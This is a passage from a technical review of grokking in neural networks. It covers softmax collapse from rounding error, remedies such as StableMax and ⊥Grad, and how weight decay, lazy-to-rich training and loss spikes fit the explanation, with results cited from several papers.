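Prieto and colleagues also induced grokking without weight decay by adding the norm of the logits to the loss. Another remedy, Taylor softmax, replaces the exponential with 1 + x + x²/2 after subtracting the smallest logit. It led to grokking sooner than StableMax or the logit penalty did, but part of its gradient passes through the subtraction and penalizes the logits, so it combines two remedies.

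Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, only delayed collapse, even with a constant of 100,000. The network can cancel any constant by making its logits larger. Label smoothing, which sets the correct class's target slightly below 1, prevented collapse, but the network failed to generalize fully. Liu and colleagues found that label smoothing can also cause loss spikes unrelated to precision.

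### Results outside grokking tasks

Ordinary image classifiers and language models generalize without a long delay, so they have less to gain from these remedies. Prieto and colleagues trained the image network ResNet18 on three image datasets and the language model GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. The figures are percentage accuracies. For WikiText-103, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top five.

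| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 87.17 | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax cross-entropy | 87.01 | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22 | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

StableMax matches softmax on the two small datasets but loses 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on WikiText-103. The number of classes probably explains much of these losses. To give the correct class a probability of 99% when its logit is a and all others are −a, StableMax needs a to be about 29 with 10 classes, 314 with ImageNet's 1,000 and 2,230 with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Softmax needs a to be only between 3 and 8. ⊥Grad stays within a point of the baseline except on CIFAR-100, where it gains 2.7 points.

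⊥Grad may still make a network less overconfident. Hedges trained ResNet18 on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with 20 random starts. Accuracy was about 75% with both SGD and ⊥Grad, but ⊥Grad lowered the average highest logit from 13.6 to 13.0. In a larger network it lowered the average from 12.1 to 8.7, again without a clear change in accuracy. The final weight norms of the ResNet18 networks were almost identical under the two methods, so ⊥Grad evidently doesn't lower the logits simply by keeping the weights small.

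Memorization does more harm when some training labels are wrong. In *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, Mai (2026) tested ⊥Grad with Adam on 500 handwritten digits, 30% of them mislabelled. ⊥Grad raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network from 52.2% to 69.0% and that of a small perceptron from 64.0% to 67.7%. With 48,000 digits, the gradients were already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so the projection removed little. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, ResNet18 eventually memorized those labels with or without ⊥Grad. The method seems to help mainly when a large part of the gradient scales the weights, as in grokking tasks.

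StableMax is used in small networks that solve puzzles by refining an answer over many passes. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model, with 5 million in its Sudoku version. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports in *Less is More* that they solved 55.0% and 87.4%, respectively, of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) write in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that the developers of both models chose StableMax for its stability. In their own related model, StableMax reached 89.9% on the same Sudokus, and two variants that grow faster, as third- and fifth-degree polynomials, reached 90.5%. These figures compare StableMax only with its close relatives, so they don't show whether it is better than softmax for such models.

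Barron and colleagues say that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But collapse affected about 3% of the tokens in the language model that Liu and colleagues trained without weight decay. Higher precision did not keep that model's logits smaller. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss computed in float32 and 498 with float64.

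Liu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequency of words. Common tokens pull the output layer's average weight vector and the hidden activity in the same direction, which makes the logits grow even without rounding error. Collapse pushes the two in opposite directions, which partly limits this growth. Removing the average weight vector from the output layer stabilized the logits, but a more precise loss had not.

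## What the result changes in earlier explanations of grokking

Most earlier explanations of grokking assume exact arithmetic. They attribute late generalization to shrinking weights, a late change in the features a network computes, or spikes in the training loss. Prieto and colleagues reinterpret all of these in terms of growing logits and softmax collapse. Experiments from 2026 support the role of growing logits but complicate the claim that collapse prevents grokking.

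### Small weights and efficient circuits

*Omnigrok* (Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking in terms of the weight norm. As the norm increases from zero, the training loss falls and stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm where it generalizes badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until their norm reaches the range where the test loss is low.

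Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, instead compare the circuits inside a network, the parts that each carry out one computation. A generalizing circuit can produce the same logits as a memorizing one with less weight norm. It also forms more slowly, so the network memorizes first and weight decay later favors the generalizing circuit. Memorizing more examples takes more norm, so below a critical amount of data, memorizing takes less norm than generalizing and weight decay does not push the network to generalize. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar sequence in their transformer, ending with a cleanup phase in which weight decay removes what the network had memorized.

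Prieto and colleagues give weight decay a simpler role. It shrinks the weights, opposing naïve loss minimization, which lengthens them along their current direction. Just after memorization, longer weights reduce the cross-entropy by more than they increase the decay penalty, so the weights keep growing. Once the cross-entropy is small enough, further growth would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the cross-entropy, and only updates that change the weights' direction still lower the total loss. This is why weight decay leads to generalization only after a delay.

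The same reasoning may explain why Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking in transformers with L1 regularization, which shrinks every weight by a fixed amount. Scaling enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, so that fixed amount can be too small to offset the growth of large weights.

A falling weight norm is not necessary for grokking, since the norm rose in the StableMax runs. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also saw it rise in transformers that grokked without weight decay. They trained these transformers on arithmetic modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked modulo 113. Their runs without a teacher fit the rounding explanation less well. With 30% of the pairs and no weight decay, the transformer did not grok within 15,000 steps even with StableMax, but it did grok with weight decay.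 Weight decay must therefore do more than prevent collapse, and slowing the growth of the logits is an obvious candidate for this additional effect.

Experiments that only vary the strength of weight decay can't distinguish between these accounts. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at λ = 0.1 and in none at λ = 1. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a perceptron grokked after 10,100 steps at λ = 0.01 and after 2,300 at λ = 0.1, but from λ = 0.3 its weights shrank almost to zero and its accuracy stayed at chance. Both accounts predict this pattern. According to *Omnigrok*, the weight norm can be too large or too small. According to Prieto and colleagues, the decay must be strong enough to offset the scaling but weak enough to let the network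 fit its data.

### Separating the weight norm from the logits

A better test changes the size of the logits while the weight norm stays fixed. Khanh did this in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, using perceptrons trained on 40% of the pairs in an addition task, with 12 random starts per setting. From step 500, when the networks had already memorized their training pairs, Khanh rescaled the weights after every update to hold their total norm at a chosen value. The baseline was the norm at which an unconstrained network grokked. Holding the norm 15% above this baseline made grokking take 3.4 times as long.

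Larger weights also produce larger logits, so Khanh then divided the logits by a constant temperature before the softmax. A network can normally cancel the temperature by enlarging its logits, but a fixed norm largely prevents this. The table gives the median results for addition modulo 59. Logit size is the average length of the logit vector after the division.

| Held norm | Temperature | Memorized at step | Grokked at step | Logit size at grokking |
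|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 175 | 3,675 | 23.9 |
| 15% higher | 1 | 175 | 12,600 | 34.3 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 175 | 6,825 | 26.5 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 175 | 4,700 | 23.1 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 200 | 3,450 | 20.9 |

Khanh estimates by interpolation that restoring the baseline logit size removes 83% of the extra delay modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97. The norm still has some effect of its own, since at equal logit size the networks with the higher norm took about 40% longer to grok modulo 59 and about 25% longer modulo 97.

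These delays don't depend on rounding. At the 15% higher norm, no training example collapsed in either format, and the networks grokked at almost the same time, after 12,750 steps in float32 and 12,160 in float64. Large logits can therefore delay generalization well before they cause collapse. This supports Prieto and colleagues' explanation of the delay, but not their explanation of why learning stops.

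The result is less clear for transformers. In a transformer modulo 59, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 again shortened the time to grokking, from 16,100 steps to 3,500. But the baseline transformer grokked after about 1,240 steps with a logit size of 208, while the slow one had a logit size of 165. Khanh considers the transformer's logits too erratic for an estimate, so the 83% and 89% figures apply only to the perceptrons.

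### Where weight decay leads

Other theories explain which solution weight decay selects. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach a continuous set of solutions that minimize the training loss. After a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift along this set in the direction that lowers their norm fastest. This timescale fits the perceptron runs of Manir and Rupa, in which the delay was close to inversely proportional to λ.

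Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves a similar result for networks trained with squared error and illustrates it with a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns addition from one training pair, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the pair but predicts 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds correctly.

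Khanh's result doesn't contradict these theories, because it concerns how long a network takes to generalize at a given norm. The theories also don't apply directly to the standard grokking tasks. Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This assumption fails for a classifier that fits all its examples with cross-entropy, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and no finite weights minimize it.

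With cross-entropy and AdamW, weight decay instead sets a limit on the logit margin, which Barron and colleagues derived. Once a weight θ has stopped changing, Adam's rescaled gradient and the decay cancel:

g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

After memorization, the gradient g shrinks as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. While g is much larger than ε, the first term has magnitude about 1 and the margin keeps growing. Once g is much smaller than ε, the first term is about g/ε, and the two terms balance when |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The margin therefore settles near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. Barron and colleagues measured 17.9 with the rewritten cross-entropy. The decay strength λ has little effect on this limit because it also enters through a logarithm. For weights of the same size, a tenfold weaker decay raises the limit by only about 2.3.

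This limit is above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so a network trained with the standard loss and default settings reaches collapse before weight decay can stop its margin from growing. With ε = 10⁻⁷ the limit is 16.1, so the margin settles just below the threshold. Prieto and colleagues say that preventing rounding errors is one of the main roles of weight decay, but weight decay doesn't do this reliably at the default ε.

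Weight decay can reduce softmax collapse. Prieto and colleagues multiplied a perceptron's initial weights by 100 and trained it on 200 handwritten digits with cross-entropy. Softmax collapse affected almost every example from the start, and without weight decay the network stopped improving. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the collapse affected fewer examples and test accuracy rose.

### From lazy to rich training

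Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by how much a network's internal features change. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ are the initial weights. Such a model can fit the training data, but it generalizes badly if the initial features don't suit the task. In rich training, the features change. Grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily and learns better features only later.

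Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. Lazy training needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs only about D. Between these amounts, the network generalizes only after it learns features. To control this delay, they multiply the network's output by a constant α. A large α lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so the features stay almost fixed and the delay is long. Making α small removes the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Large initial weights also make training lazy, which would explain why *Omnigrok* found grokking in networks that start with them.

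Kumar and colleagues also trained a perceptron on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose, so grokking doesn't always require a falling norm or regularization. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to conflict with this result. The two cases probably differ in how completely the network has fitted its data. When the squared error is exactly zero, its gradient vanishes and only weight decay can still move the weights, but Kumar and colleagues' network had a low training loss that was still falling.

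In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. Training first favors solutions that overfit and later ones that generalize. Without weight decay, a network that keeps widening its margins can make the same transition, but perhaps less sharply and, with cross-entropy, extremely slowly. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu, Jin and colleagues that plain gradient descent would need around 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Exact arithmetic alone would therefore not make such a network grok in practice, because the network also needs an optimizer such as Adam that keeps its steps large.

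Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains much of the delay. They add that larger weights or outputs bring softmax collapse sooner, and offer this as a reason why networks trained with cross-entropy so often need regularization to leave lazy training. Squared error doesn't have this problem, because each output has a fixed target. Doubling a correct-class output that is already at its target of 1 raises its squared error from 0 to 1. Scaling up the outputs therefore soon stops lowering the loss, which fits the reports of grokking without regularization in shallow networks trained with squared error.

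When Prieto and colleagues trained networks with more than one hidden layer on squared error without regularization, no value of α led to grokking. Softmax collapse can't have caused this failure, because the loss has no softmax. Prieto and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it means that a network without regularization can fail to grok for reasons other than the rounding error they identified.

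Khanh's temperature experiment also fits the lazy-to-rich account, because dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as lowering α. Khanh attributes the shorter delay to a less saturated softmax, but less lazy training could also have caused it.

The squared-error runs add to the doubt. In those runs, the targets kept the logit size close to 1 and changing the temperature barely affected it, so Khanh could not use temperature to recover the delay. A 15% higher norm still made grokking take 1.9 times as long modulo 59 and 1.7 times as long modulo 97. Khanh does not explain this remaining effect, but lazier training with larger weights is one possibility.

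### How collapse causes slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, described networks that grokked without weight decay while their training loss repeatedly jumped from near zero. These spikes, called slingshots, appeared with Adam and often coincided with jumps in test accuracy. Thilak and colleagues thought the optimizer caused them by repeatedly crossing the limit of stable training. Prieto and colleagues guessed that the spikes help a network generalize by keeping it out of full softmax collapse, but left open whether collapse also causes the spikes.

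Liu and colleagues have since traced the spikes to collapse, in these steps:

1. Collapse leaves the gradients across classes unbalanced, so the output layer's average weight vector and the last hidden layer's average activity drift apart at a growing rate.
2. Examples with more probability left on the wrong classes move faster in this drift, so examples of the same class spread apart.
3. Some of these examples lose so much of their margin that they fall back below the collapse threshold. Their correct-class gradient then jumps from zero to at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.
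4. Adam has been dividing by a running average of very small gradients, around 3 × 10⁻⁹. That average can't adjust at once, so the returning gradient produces an unusually large step.

For a learning rate of 0.001, Liu and colleagues calculated that step to be 4 × 10⁻⁴ and observed the same value, up from about 10⁻⁵ before the spike. The step is less than half the learning rate, but many output weights move by this amount at once, which makes the predictions almost random. The larger gradients then raise Adam's running average, the network fits its data again, and the cycle can repeat. Barron and colleagues point out that weight decay can also pull examples back below the threshold by shrinking the weights.

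Two tests by Liu and colleagues support this explanation. The spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in float64, and also when they used zero-sum projection. The projection is the more specific test because it removes the imbalance that starts the drift but leaves the softmax's precision unchanged.

Adam's adaptive rescaling matters only because it makes the steps large. Once one network's loss had reached exactly zero, Liu and colleagues switched it from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. The loss spiked at about the same time as in the Adam run but never recovered.

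On the image dataset CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four architectures but not with ResNet18, where the probability left on the wrong classes fell too fast for the drift to become exponential. The theory may also fit shallow networks less well because it assumes that the earlier layers can produce almost any features.

### When rounding errors help

Collapse does not always prevent grokking. Liu and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 without weight decay, and although it collapsed repeatedly, its test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes push the network towards solutions that generalize better. The pattern alone doesn't establish this, since a matching run without spikes might have generalized as well or sooner.

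Barron and colleagues offer another explanation for networks with LayerNorm before the output layer. LayerNorm rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, so larger weights before it don't produce larger logits. But each spike enlarges those weights, and a step of the same length changes the direction of larger weights less, so the spike acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. Barron and colleagues found that spikes were harmful in networks without LayerNorm, especially when there was no weight decay.

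Rounding seems to have helped even without LayerNorm when Khanh compared float32 and float64 networks, holding the norm 25% above the baseline in both. Only the float32 networks grokked, with 31% of their training examples collapsed. Khanh calls this transition spurious and leaves it out of the fitted relation between norm and delay, but the networks did generalize by the 90% criterion used for the other runs. The collapse may have set off the kind of instability that Liu and colleagues describe, though this comparison doesn't test that. The fixed, unusually high norm also makes the setting quite different from ordinary training without weight decay. Still, partial collapse doesn't always stop a network from grokking.

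Much smaller rounding differences can also decide whether a particular run groks. Ootani trained the 11,856-weight transformer from 300 random seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. For each seed, the two runs had the same initial weights, data and batch order, and differed only in the order in which the processor added numbers. This changed the outcome for 49 seeds, with 70% test accuracy as the criterion for grokking, but the number of runs that grokked changed little, from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number that grokked went from 86 to 85.

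These flips differ from softmax collapse, which pushes outcomes in a consistent direction. They may be more common in such a small task, since addition modulo 10 has only 100 possible pairs. But they mean a single float32 run and a single float64 run can differ by chance, even without collapse. Khanh's comparison is less vulnerable to this because it uses medians over several random starts.
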